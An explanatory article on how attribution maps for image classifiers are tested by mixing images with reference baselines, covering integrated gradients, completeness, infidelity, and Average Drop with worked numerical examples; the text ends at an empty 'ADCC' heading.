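# Interpolating between an image and a reference image to evaluate explanations of image models

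## What is being mixed, and why

An attribution map assigns each pixel or small patch of an image a number for how much it contributed to the output of an image classifier, a program that labels photographs with words such as "goldfish" or "truck". Developers use these maps to find out what a classifier relied on, for instance whether it labeled a photograph "cow" because of the animal or the grass around it. There is no known correct map to compare against, so researchers usually test a map by experiment. They mix the image with a reference image, which represents the absence of information and which most papers call the baseline. They use the map to set how much of each original pixel to keep, and they record how the classifier's score changes.

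### The classifier's scores

A classifier returns one score for each class on a fixed list. The list for ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of this research, has 1,000 classes. The last layer of the network produces a raw number for each class, the logit, which can be of any size and can be negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

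p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k))

Here z(c) is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes k. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A class's probability depends on the logits of all the classes, so it can change even when the class's own logit doesn't. Suppose a model gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, and covering part of the image raises the second logit to 4 without changing the others. The first class's probability drops from 0.67 to 0.12, although its logit is still 2. When a probability is close to 1, the logit can fall a lot while the probability barely changes. A class with a logit of 12 and a single rival at 0 has a probability above 0.999, and still does after its logit falls to 8.

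Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should account for the class's logit or its probability, and the tests differ in the same way. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) allows either. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined two widely used tests, which remove or restore pixels step by step and measure the class probability. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same two tests in terms of logits.

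There is a good case for using probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that they are the network's intended output and that logits are an intermediate step, because networks normally learn from a loss that applies softmax before comparing the output with the target. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes a small alteration to a network that adds the same amount to every logit, and that amount depends on the units in one corner of a late layer. Softmax cancels the addition, so the probabilities don't change, but the maps computed from the logits are badly distorted. Logits are still useful in practice because they keep changing when the probability is at its maximum. In the comparison in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024),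 methods that accumulate gradients along a path between two images did better with logits, and methods that read their map off a layer of the network did better with probabilities. A test result is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says which score was used. Below, f(x) is the score of one chosen class on image x, and the class stays fixed when the image changes, even if another class then scores higher.

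### Why there is no correct map to compare with

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents two common ways of making a map. The older one takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes for a small change in the pixel's value. Grad-CAM instead uses a layer inside the network, usually the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the weighted grids and drops the negative values. The resulting map has low resolution. In the sign-language classifier of *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of a 14 × 14 map covers 16 × 16 pixels.

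These methods, and many others, give different maps for the same image and class. Comparing the maps with a box that people have drawn around the object can't reliably show which is right. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier chose "car" partly because of the road, a map that marks the road is correct, but the comparison counts it as a mistake.

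In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two qualities that such comparisons confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the odd highlights would put them on their guard, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works.

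Something similar happens with real maps. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, examined a photograph of a truck for which one method had marked the back bumper, a reasonable part to mark. When they perturbed the image in a box over the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. The experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) used classifiers whose training images contained a planted shortcut, a cue that goes along with the label but isn't part of the object. The training objectives that most improved how plausible the maps looked were mostly not the ones that most reduced the classifiers' reliance on the shortcut.

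*Poly-CAM* (2022) uses removal tests but treats visual assessment as the gold standard, because removing pixels tends to produce images unlike any ordinary photograph. That concern is serious, but visual assessment doesn't resolve it, because people looking at a map judge whether it seems plausible. Picard and colleagues attribute a good deal of confirmation bias to the early period when researchers assessed maps mostly by looking at them.

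Synthetic images come closest to providing a correct explanation to compare against. In *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of test cases for explanation methods, each image contains a shape to classify, and the expected map covers the shape and a contour three pixels wide around it. The package's tabular tests come with handcrafted models whose workings are known exactly, but its image tests do not. The expected map therefore shows where the evidence is, but we have to assume that a trained network used it.

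### The mixture

Researchers can instead treat the map as a claim about the model and test it. If the map is right, removing the pixels it marks as important should lower the score, and removing the pixels it marks as unimportant should leave the score roughly the same. Jacovi and Goldberg call this erasure and describe it as a stress test.

With text, one can strike out a word. An image classifier usually needs a complete grid of numbers, and no pixel can be left empty. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, make the general point that most models require all their inputs, so anyone who wants to remove one must first decide what goes in its place. One early method avoids the decision by training a separate model for every subset of inputs, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional pixel. For images the usual solution is to take the missing values from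 the reference image:

m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r

In this formula, x is the original image, r is a reference image of the same size, and m is a mask that holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The sign ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel keeps its own value where m is 1, takes the reference's value where m is 0, and becomes a weighted average of the two in between. Fong and Vedaldi wrote the operation this way for references of a constant colour and of random noise. In their version for blur, the mask sets the strength of the blur at each pixel, whereas the formula would blend the sharp image with a single blurred copy. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) covers both cases with a more general definition, which allows any rule for combining two images that returns the first image when the mask is at one extreme and the second when it is at the other.

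The formula's effect depends on the mask m. If m has the same value α at every pixel, the whole image fades evenly towards the reference. If m contains only zeros and ones, each pixel either keeps its value or takes the reference's. If m varies across pixels and includes values between zero and one, it is a soft mask, which mixes more of the reference into some parts of the image than others.

A four-pixel example shows the difference. The image is x = (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the reference is all black, r = (0, 0, 0, 0). The classifier is f(x) = 5x₁ + 5x₂ + 2.5x₃, so the fourth pixel has no effect. The image scores 4 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8, and the reference scores 0.

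| Image | Mask m | Pixel values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) | 8 |
| Fade, α = 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 4 |
| Replacement of the first two pixels | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| Soft mask | (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.8, 0.45, 0.1, 0) | 6.5 |
| Reference | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

With a black reference, the second half of the formula is zero, and the mixture is the image multiplied by the mask. Many papers write only this multiplication, as Petsiuk and colleagues do for their random masks, so a reader can easily miss that they have chosen a reference. The choice can greatly change the score. If the reference is mid-grey, with 0.5 at every pixel, replacing the first two pixels gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2). The two pixels that are supposed to be missing are now the brightest in the image, and the score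 falls from 8 to 6, instead of to 1 as with the black reference.

The common reference images are a flat colour (black, white, grey or the dataset's mean colour), a blurred copy of the original, random noise and, as in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021), a counterpart image of another class.

Mixtures are also used to make the maps themselves. Covert and colleagues identified 26 explanation methods that work by removing inputs. Petsiuk and colleagues, for example, score many randomly masked copies of an image and average the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high. They make each soft mask by enlarging a small grid of zeros and ones with interpolation, because masking pixels independently can make the score jump for reasons unrelated to the content of the image.

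A fade treats all pixels alike, so a single fade cannot show that one map is better than another, but it shows how the score builds up between the two images. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), the score of an ImageNet network rises quickly as the image emerges from the reference, then levels off while the picture is still far from fully visible. The gradient at the complete image may therefore be close to zero even for pixels on which the network depends heavily. To deal with this, a method called integrated gradients adds up the gradients over the whole fade and multiplies the total for each pixel by the difference between image and reference at that pixel.

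The overlap between making maps and testing them is awkward because a method may replace pixels with black to produce its map and then be evaluated with a test that does the same. Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods in one common test changes considerably with the reference image.

### Three kinds of test

Tests of attribution maps differ in how many mixtures they use. An end-point test uses none. It compares the map only with the difference between the scores of the original image and the reference, f(x) − f(r). In the usual version, the numbers in the map should add up to that difference, a property called completeness. An end-point test can show whether a map accounts for the whole change in the score, but not whether the credit has gone to the right pixels. In the four-pixel example, multiplying each pixel by its gradient gives the map (4, 3, 1, 0), which adds up to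 8 as it should. The same numbers in reverse order, (0, 1, 3, 4), also add up to 8, although this map gives the most credit to the one pixel that has no effect. The plain gradient, (5, 5, 2.5, 0), adds up to 12.5 and fails. Fong and Vedaldi also object to the plain gradient because, for a linear classifier like this one, it is the same for every image.

A single-mixture test turns the map into a mask, mixes the image with the reference once, and scores the result. Dividing the map (4, 3, 1, 0) by its largest value gives the soft mask in the table, which preserves 6.5 of the original 8 points. The reversed map preserves only 1.5. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) uses this procedure when it multiplies the image by the map, runs the result through the classifier, and compares the new score with the original. This test can show whether the parts the map marks are enough to sustain the output. Using 1 − m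 as the mask removes those parts, so the test shows whether the output depends on them.

The two results can conflict. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and a map marks one of them. The score for "dog" may barely change whether we keep only the marked dog or remove it, because one dog remains either way. Shanklin and colleagues show that the corresponding measures for text can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when only the marked words are kept, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is how much it falls when those words are removed, so a large fall is good. In their view, neither measure is mistaken, because the general requirement of faithfulness doesn't specify which comparison should count, and that choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

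A path test scores a sequence of mixtures leading from one end-point to the other, with pixels changed in the order given by the map. The deletion test replaces the image's pixels with the reference, starting with the most important. If the four pixels are replaced with black one at a time, the scores are 8, 4, 1, 0, 0 for the map (4, 3, 1, 0) and 8, 8, 7, 4, 0 for the reversed map. The insertion test starts from the reference and restores the image's pixels. These tests show whether a map ranks the pixels by their effect on the score. The results depend only on the ranking, not on the sizes of the map's values, so (400, 3, 1, 0) would do exactly as well as (4, 3, 1, 0).

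The sign-language study used a random deletion order as a control for the order set by Grad-CAM. Over 200 test images, the area under the deletion curve was 0.081 for Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 for the random one, where a smaller area means the score fell sooner. This shows that the Grad-CAM map contains real information about the network, but a much better map might still exist. The paper takes the result as confirmation that the marked region is the evidence the network relies on, which is a little too strong.

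The subject of the images sometimes affects which test is worth running. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports both single-mixture and path tests for a plant disease classifier, using photographs that are mostly leaf. It gives more weight to insertion and to the drop in confidence on the masked image than to deletion, because the first two test whether the marked region is sufficient, whereas deletion at first removes only a small compact patch. The reasoning is fair, but a reader would want to know whether the preference came before or after the results.

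## Checking the total against the two end-points

Integrated gradients is the method most closely tied to the end-point test. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that its attributions add up to f(x) − f(r) for any reference image.

### Why the gradients add up

Integrated gradients follows the fade from r to x, in which the mixture at stage α is r + α(x − r). If α rises by a small amount, pixel i changes by that amount times (xᵢ − rᵢ). The score changes by the pixel's gradient times the change in the pixel, added up over all pixels. The rate at which the score changes during the fade is therefore

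df/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where the gradients are those at the current mixture, not at the original image. Adding up this rate over the whole fade must give the total change in the score, f(x) − f(r), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The right-hand side is a sum with one term per pixel, so we can add up each pixel's term separately and call the result its attribution:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

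Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(r)

The second line is the completeness property. Its proof requires only that the score be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere, as it does in the usual networks. In the four-pixel classifier above, the gradient is the same at every stage of the fade, so integrated gradients gives the same map as multiplying each pixel by its gradient.

Completeness gives the numbers in a map a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as grounding the magnitude and sign of the attributions, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes each attribution as a contribution to a portion of the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when people use the score as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label.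 They also recommend a reference whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the score itself. For one molecule, they could report that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of a network's prediction and all other pairs −3%.

### The gap left by the sum

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network. In practice, one evaluates the gradient at m evenly spaced stages of the fade and averages:

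aᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − rᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient at r + (k/m)(x − r), for k = 1 to m

The total then differs from f(x) − f(r) by some amount. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(r), and they advise developers to check the gap and add steps if it is too large. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which was highly nonlinear. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses 500 and points out that the advice to check the gap doesn't specify how large is too large. It suggests comparing the gap with the size of the output.

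The one-variable function f(t) = 1 − ReLU(1 − t), used by Sundararajan and colleagues, shows where the gap comes from. ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so f(t) equals t until t reaches 1, then stays at 1. At t = 2, the gradient is 0, so a map based on the plain gradient attributes nothing to t, although f(2) is 1 and f(0) is 0.

With 0 as the reference, the fade runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). With a single step, the sum uses only the gradient at t = 2 and gives 0, so the gap is 1. Five steps give an attribution of 0.8, and 25 steps give 0.96. Multiplying the input by its gradient, a common shortcut, is the same as integrated gradients with one step and a reference of zero.

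If we take 1 as the reference instead, the fade runs from 1 to 2, where the function is flat. The attribution is 0, which equals f(2) − f(1), so it passes the end-point test, as the attribution with a reference of 0 did. The two attributions differ because the first explains why the output is 1 instead of 0, while the second explains why the output is the same as at t = 1. The one-step shortcut fails the test with a reference of 0 and passes with a reference of 1, so a developer who reports that a map passed has to say which reference image they used.

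A large gap between the total attribution and the difference in the model's output at the two end-points shows that the sum has not converged, but a small gap doesn't guarantee that every pixel's attribution is accurate, because errors with opposite signs can cancel.

### Why the total does not settle the split

For a given reference, completeness allows only one answer when the function has one variable, but it allows more than one when there are two. For example, if f = x₁·x₂ and both inputs go from 0 to 1, the score also goes from 0 to 1, and it is 1 only when both inputs are present.

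Along the straight path, x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. The same holds for x₂, so integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5). If x₁ instead moves first while x₂ stays at 0, the gradient for x₁ is 0 throughout, so its attribution is 0. When x₂ then moves, x₁ is already 1, so the gradient for x₂ is 1 and its attribution is 1. The result is (0, 1), which also adds up to 1.

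Sundararajan and colleagues call any method that adds up gradients along some path from the reference to the image a path method. All path methods are complete, and they are the only methods that always satisfy both completeness and three further axioms. The first is that an input the function doesn't depend on should get zero. The second is that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of theirs. The third is that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. The straight path is the only single path that also treats interchangeable inputs alike, a requirement that would rule out (0, 1) for the product.

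If a method may average over several paths, it can give other attributions. For example, Shapley values, from game theory, come from moving the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the results. For the product, this average is also (0.5, 0.5). For min(x₁, x₂), with the inputs going from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the straight path gives (1, 0), because x₁ is always the smaller input, while the average over orders gives (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. They object to the average over orders on practical grounds, since even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network for an image of 100 × 100 pixels and passes through mixtures of the image and the reference that may look unlike anything in training.

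*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews the results that single out the straight path. It describes the agreement among several sets of axioms as encouraging, but notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms are good reasons to prefer a method, but they can't show that a particular map reflects what a particular network used.

A map can also pass this check without using a path. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Local Completeness* that any map that doesn't add up to zero can be multiplied by a constant to give the right total. Even a flat map, which gives every pixel the same number, will then pass. In the four-pixel example, that map is (2, 2, 2, 2).

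### Checking parts of the image

We can apply the same check to parts of the image. If a map attributes 3 points of the score to a group of pixels, replacing that group with the corresponding pixels from the reference should lower the score by 3.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) generalized this to a property called Sensitivity-n in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A map satisfies it if, for every group of n pixels, the attributions add up to the drop in the score when those pixels are set to zero. When n is the total number of pixels, Sensitivity-n is completeness with a reference of zero. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction, because it removes one pixel at a time and records the drop.

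Unless the model behaves linearly, no map can have values that add up to the score drop for every group of pixels removed. For example, take the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Removing x₁, x₂ or both lowers the score by 1, so a map would have to give each input 1 and have the two add up to 1. There are more groups than pixels, and one number per pixel can't express that the two inputs contribute only in combination.

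To test each method, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random groups of n pixels from an image and calculated the correlation between the groups' total attributions and the drops in the score when those pixels were removed. They averaged the result over a thousand examples per dataset and varied n from one pixel to about 80% of them. Occlusion did best for the smallest groups and worse as the groups grew. Integrated gradients was better suited to larger groups, where pixels act together. On a very shallow text classifier, all the methods did almost perfectly because the network behaved almost linearly.

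This version of the check no longer requires the map to account for the size of the change in the score, because doubling every number in a map leaves the correlation unchanged. It does catch the flat map, because all groups of n pixels then have the same total, which leaves no variation to correlate.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with an average squared error, which does depend on size. They call it infidelity:

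infidelity = average over I of [Σᵢ Iᵢ·φᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here I is the amount subtracted from each pixel, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses, and φᵢ is the explanation's value for pixel i, expressed per unit of change. The first term is the change in score that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual change. If I is always x − r, there is only one change to predict, and the infidelity is zero exactly when φ multiplied by x − r is complete. Other choices of I remove random groups of pixels, use several references or add noise to the reference.

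The distribution chosen for I determines which explanation is best. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is best if I is a tiny change to one pixel at a time, occlusion is best if I removes one whole pixel at a time, and the Shapley value is best for a particular distribution over groups. For images, they object to removing scattered pixels at random, as Ancona and colleagues did, because the surrounding pixels still carry most of the information. They remove square patches instead.

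They also derive the explanation with the lowest infidelity for a given distribution of perturbations. With square patches on ImageNet, its infidelity was 0.04, against 0.24 for integrated gradients and 0.25 for the gradient. This is expected, since the explanation was fitted to minimize infidelity. Their study with people is better evidence. They trained one classifier that relied on a picture of a bird or frog and another that relied on a caption beside it, and asked 16 people to say from the explanations which half the classifier used. People were right 88% of the time with the fitted explanation and 53% with integrated gradients, while guessing would give 50%. The fitted explanation had an advantage, because its perturbations removed exactly the left or right half of the image, and participants had to choose between those halves.

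Haddad and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. Their check keeps a region of the image, replaces everything else with black, and compares the remaining score with the sum of the attributions in that region. They call the difference the completeness gap. Their method, soft local completeness, starts from an initial map and adjusts it over 500 steps to make the following sum small:

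(1 / 2|M|) · Σₘ (1/|m|) · [f(xᵐ) − f(r) − Σ aᵢ over the pixels in m]²

M is a set of |M| random masks, mask m keeps |m| pixels, and xᵐ is the image with only those pixels left. The method also penalizes maps that are rough or that spread credit widely. In an illustration of the method, a photograph of an owl and three copies with different parts blacked out all have a response of 0.8. The credit in each image's visible region must then sum to 0.8, so if no values are negative, all the credit must lie in the central stripe that the four images share, where the owl is.

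Removing a region and keeping it test different things and can give different results, as the product x₁·x₂ shows. The table gives equal weight to three regions: x₁ alone, x₂ alone, and both together. Infidelity is calculated by removing each region, and the local completeness loss by keeping it, without the two penalties. Lower is better for both.

| Map for x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) | Total (should be 1) | Infidelity | Local completeness loss |
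|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), straight path | 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| (0, 1), x₁ moved first | 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| (1, 1), gradient times input | 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| (0.67, 0.67), lowest infidelity | 1.33 | 0.111 | 0.157 |
| (0.25, 0.25), lowest local loss | 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.042 |

Both checks distinguish (0.5, 0.5) from (0, 1), which the total cannot do. But the best map under either check fails completeness. Removing either input destroys the whole score, which pushes both attributions up towards 1, while keeping only one input preserves none of the score, which pushes them down towards 0. A map that does better on subsets may therefore do worse on the total, so a developer has to decide which matters more.

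Haddad and colleagues compared their method with others on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With the DenseNet201 network, their maps had an area under the insertion curve of 60.5%, against 58.0% for Grad-CAM and 44.1% for integrated gradients (higher is better). The areas under the deletion curve were 9.1%, 13.0% and 11.2% (lower is better). Integrated gradients is complete by design and Grad-CAM isn't, yet Grad-CAM did better on insertion and integrated gradients did better on deletion. This supports the view of Haddad and colleagues that completeness of the whole map is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

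The high scores of their own method are somewhat less informative, because they fitted it to scores on masked images and then tested it on masked images. They also used FunnyBirds, a benchmark that removes whole parts of a bird and trains the classifier on images with such removals. Their method scored 0.78 there with another network, ResNet50, ahead of 0.73 for the next best method and 0.63 for integrated gradients. That lead is harder to attribute to the overlap between fitting and testing.

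*Not All CAMs Are Complete* continues work on this idea with Grad-CAM-type maps. It derives the weights that minimize infidelity for these maps, and according to its subtitle, completeness is the key to faithfulness.

### Attribution error as the only test

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, go further and argue for judging a map by its attribution error, the difference between the sum of its attributions and f(x) − f(r), instead of by comparing it with human judgment or removing pixels. They say that comparison with human judgment assumes that people see things in the best possible way and that the model has learned to see them the same way. They also argue that removing pixels disrupts the relationships between them, which carry much of an image's information, so the scores are unreliable.

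They also want the reference to be chosen from the input alone. A developer may use any image, but to explain a single image they recommend one that is all zeros, because black is the implicit starting point when people describe a picture and when a model processes pixel values. With a black reference, integrated gradients gives no credit to black pixels, even where they form part of the object. They reject the advice to look for a reference with a score near zero. Their main example is DETR, a network that labels the objects in a photograph and draws a box around each, which still outputs nonzero box coordinates and class scores when given a black image. The objection is sound, because there is no reason to expect a natural reference that gives a box coordinate of zero. It is better to report the difference between the two outputs.

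They apply integrated gradients to features inside the network, and get the reference features by running a black image through the earlier layers. On 1,194 photographs from the COCO dataset, they compared this with ODAM, a method for object detectors that uses a single gradient. They used 256 steps, and 2,000 for images whose relative error was above 0.5. For the class probability, the error was 0.98 for ODAM, 0.27 for their method on features from an early part of the network, and 0.03 on features from a later part. Processing took 169 minutes for the early features, 36 for the later ones and 3 for ODAM. An error of 0.27 is large for a probability, which can't exceed 1, so even this many steps can leave a considerable gap.

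They compared their method with LayerCAM on 5,000 ImageNet images, using the image classifier VGG. LayerCAM uses one gradient and discards its negative values. At the earliest of VGG's five stages, the error was 288 for LayerCAM, 9.3 for a version that kept the negative values, and 0.18 for integrated gradients.

These results confirm that many steps approximate an integral better than one does. Cui and Fan say that integrated gradients is bound to be more precise and that an extensive comparison is hardly needed. They also concede that, strictly speaking, the comparison with ODAM isn't appropriate, because ODAM implicitly uses an all-zero set of internal features as its reference, and no known image corresponds to it. Some of ODAM's error therefore comes from evaluating it against a different reference.

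They found small attribution errors for features from different layers, although the maps looked quite different, and concluded that the maps are equally valid and reflect different stages of processing. That may be so, but it also means that a developer can't use the error to decide which of two different-looking maps is the better explanation, which is usually what a test is for.

For f(t) = 1 − ReLU(1 − t) at t = 2, the attribution is 1 with a reference of 0 and 0 with a reference of 1. The attribution error is zero in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer either reference. Cui and Fan could accept this, since they hold that an attribution always explains a difference between two inputs. But they prefer a reference of zero because of an argument about how people and models perceive images, which the attribution error can't check.

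The product x₁·x₂ is a more serious problem for them. They argue against removing inputs with the example of a couple who have a child. Without the man there would be no child, so a removal test gives him all the credit, which is clearly wrong. This example is the product going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with the parents as the inputs. The attribution error is zero if the credit is split equally, but it is also zero if the man gets all of it, if the woman gets all of it, or if he gets 5 and she gets −4. The test they recommend would therefore accept the answer they call wrong. Infidelity distinguishes the equal split from the one-sided ones, at 0.167 against 0.333 in the table above, but it does so by removing inputs, so their objection applies to it too.

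## Scoring one mixture made from the map

A developer can show the classifier only what the map marks, instead of checking sums. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017), which presents a variant of Grad-CAM, bases two measures on this idea: Average Drop and Increase in Confidence. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists both among the common measures for class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM.

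### From map to mask

In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh (2021) enlarge the map to the size of the image and scale its values to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the range. They multiply the image by the scaled map to make the mixture, then compare the probability of the class on the mixture with its probability on the original image.

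The reference is therefore black, unless the multiplication comes after the training set's average colour has been subtracted from the image, as many networks require. Zero then represents the average colour, and the picture fades to grey.

The scaling produces the same mask if every value in the map is doubled or increased by the same amount, so whether the attributions satisfy completeness doesn't affect the result. When the map contains negative values, the scaling can also leave pixels with zero attribution partly visible. For example, the attributions (4, 0, −4) become the mask (1, 0.5, 0), so the middle pixel stays half visible. Grad-CAM avoids this problem because it sets negative values to zero before the scaling.

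### Average Drop and Increase in Confidence

If x̃ᵢ is the mixture made from image xᵢ, and there are N images, the two measures are

Average Drop = (100 / N) · Σᵢ max(0, f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)) / f(xᵢ)

Increase in Confidence = (100 / N) · (number of images for which f(x̃ᵢ) > f(xᵢ))

A fall in probability from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%. If the probability rises, the drop is counted as zero, and the image counts towards Increase in Confidence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expected some rises, because hiding a distracting background can make the object easier to classify. A good explanation has a low Average Drop and a high Increase in Confidence.

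Dividing by the original score treats a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 the same as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. It also requires a positive score, which rules out logits. In the documentation for the pytorch-grad-cam library, *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the function for this test works on softmax outputs.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula with the mixture's score in the denominator. Chattopadhyay and colleagues divide by the original score, as does the supplement to *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023). Dividing by the mixture's score would make a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 a drop of 700% instead of 87.5%. The printed formula is probably a slip, because the paper later uses one minus the drop as part of a composite score, which makes sense only if the drop cannot exceed 100%.

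The 2023 supplement also reports separate results for the model's predicted class and the true class. The choice of class matters for misclassified images, because the true class may start with a tiny probability that can change by a large percentage.

In the first results, on the ImageNet validation set with the network VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ had an Average Drop of 36.84% against 46.56% for Grad-CAM, and an Increase in Confidence of 17.05% against 13.42%. On the smaller PASCAL VOC dataset, Grad-CAM++ again had the lower drop, 19.53% against 28.54%, but Grad-CAM had the higher Increase in Confidence, 21.43% against 18.96%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count the VOC results as further support for their method, although each method did better on one of the two measures.

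The name "Average Drop" now covers some tests where a large drop is good and others where a small drop is good. *Multi-Head Explainer* (2025) uses it for the fall in confidence after removing the marked region, where a large fall is good. *G-CAME* (2023), which explains object detectors, also removes the top 20% of pixels and fills them with a mean value. Jung and Oh avoid the confusion by calling the removal test Average Drop in Deletion, which uses 1 − m as the mask. To interpret a reported Average Drop of 30%, a reader has to check whether the classifier saw the image with the marked region kept or removed.

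### Why a dim copy of the picture does well

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.90. A map with the value 0.5 at every pixel makes a mixture that is a darker copy of the photograph. Most classifiers handle darker photographs well, so the probability might fall to 0.81, a drop of 10%. A second map marks only the dog, so its mixture blacks out everything else, including the lawn and the lead. The classifier had used these a little, and the probability falls to 0.63, a drop of 30%. Average Drop therefore gives the better score to the first map, even though that map doesn't show where the evidence is.

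Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, demonstrated the problem with a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM. Its map is 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, where it is 0. They ran it beside real methods on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with six networks. These are their percentages for VGG-16:

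| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Increase in Confidence (higher is better) | Coherency (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 89.34 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 |

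Fake-CAM beats every real method on the first two measures. Its Increase in Confidence is close to 50%, probably because blacking out one corner pixel slightly raises the score about as often as it lowers it, and a rise of any size counts.

Real methods can benefit in the same way. On the network ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ had a lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM, 12.82% against 32.99%, but its maps also left about twice as much of the image visible. Map size doesn't explain everything, since Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16 with smaller maps. But Score-CAM has another advantage, because it builds its maps with nearly the same operation that the test uses to judge them. It weights each feature map by the score the classifier gives when that feature map masks the image. A method that optimises its mask to raise the score has an even more direct advantage.

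Grad-CAM's Average Drop on VGG-16 is 66.42% here and 46.56% in the paper by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, on the same dataset. That difference is twice Grad-CAM++'s lead over Grad-CAM in that paper, so scores from different papers should not be ranked together.

Running the test in both directions would expose the flat map. Since 1 − 0.5 is 0.5, keeping what the map marks and removing it both produce the same darker photograph and the same 10% drop. With a good map, the drop should be small when the marked parts are kept and large when they are removed. For the best version of their method on ImageNet, Jung and Oh report an Average Drop of 27.48% and an Average Drop in Deletion of 33.03%, which are surprisingly close. Soft masks leave much of the picture visible both ways, and many photographs contain more evidence than the classifier needs.

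### Adding penalties: ADCC

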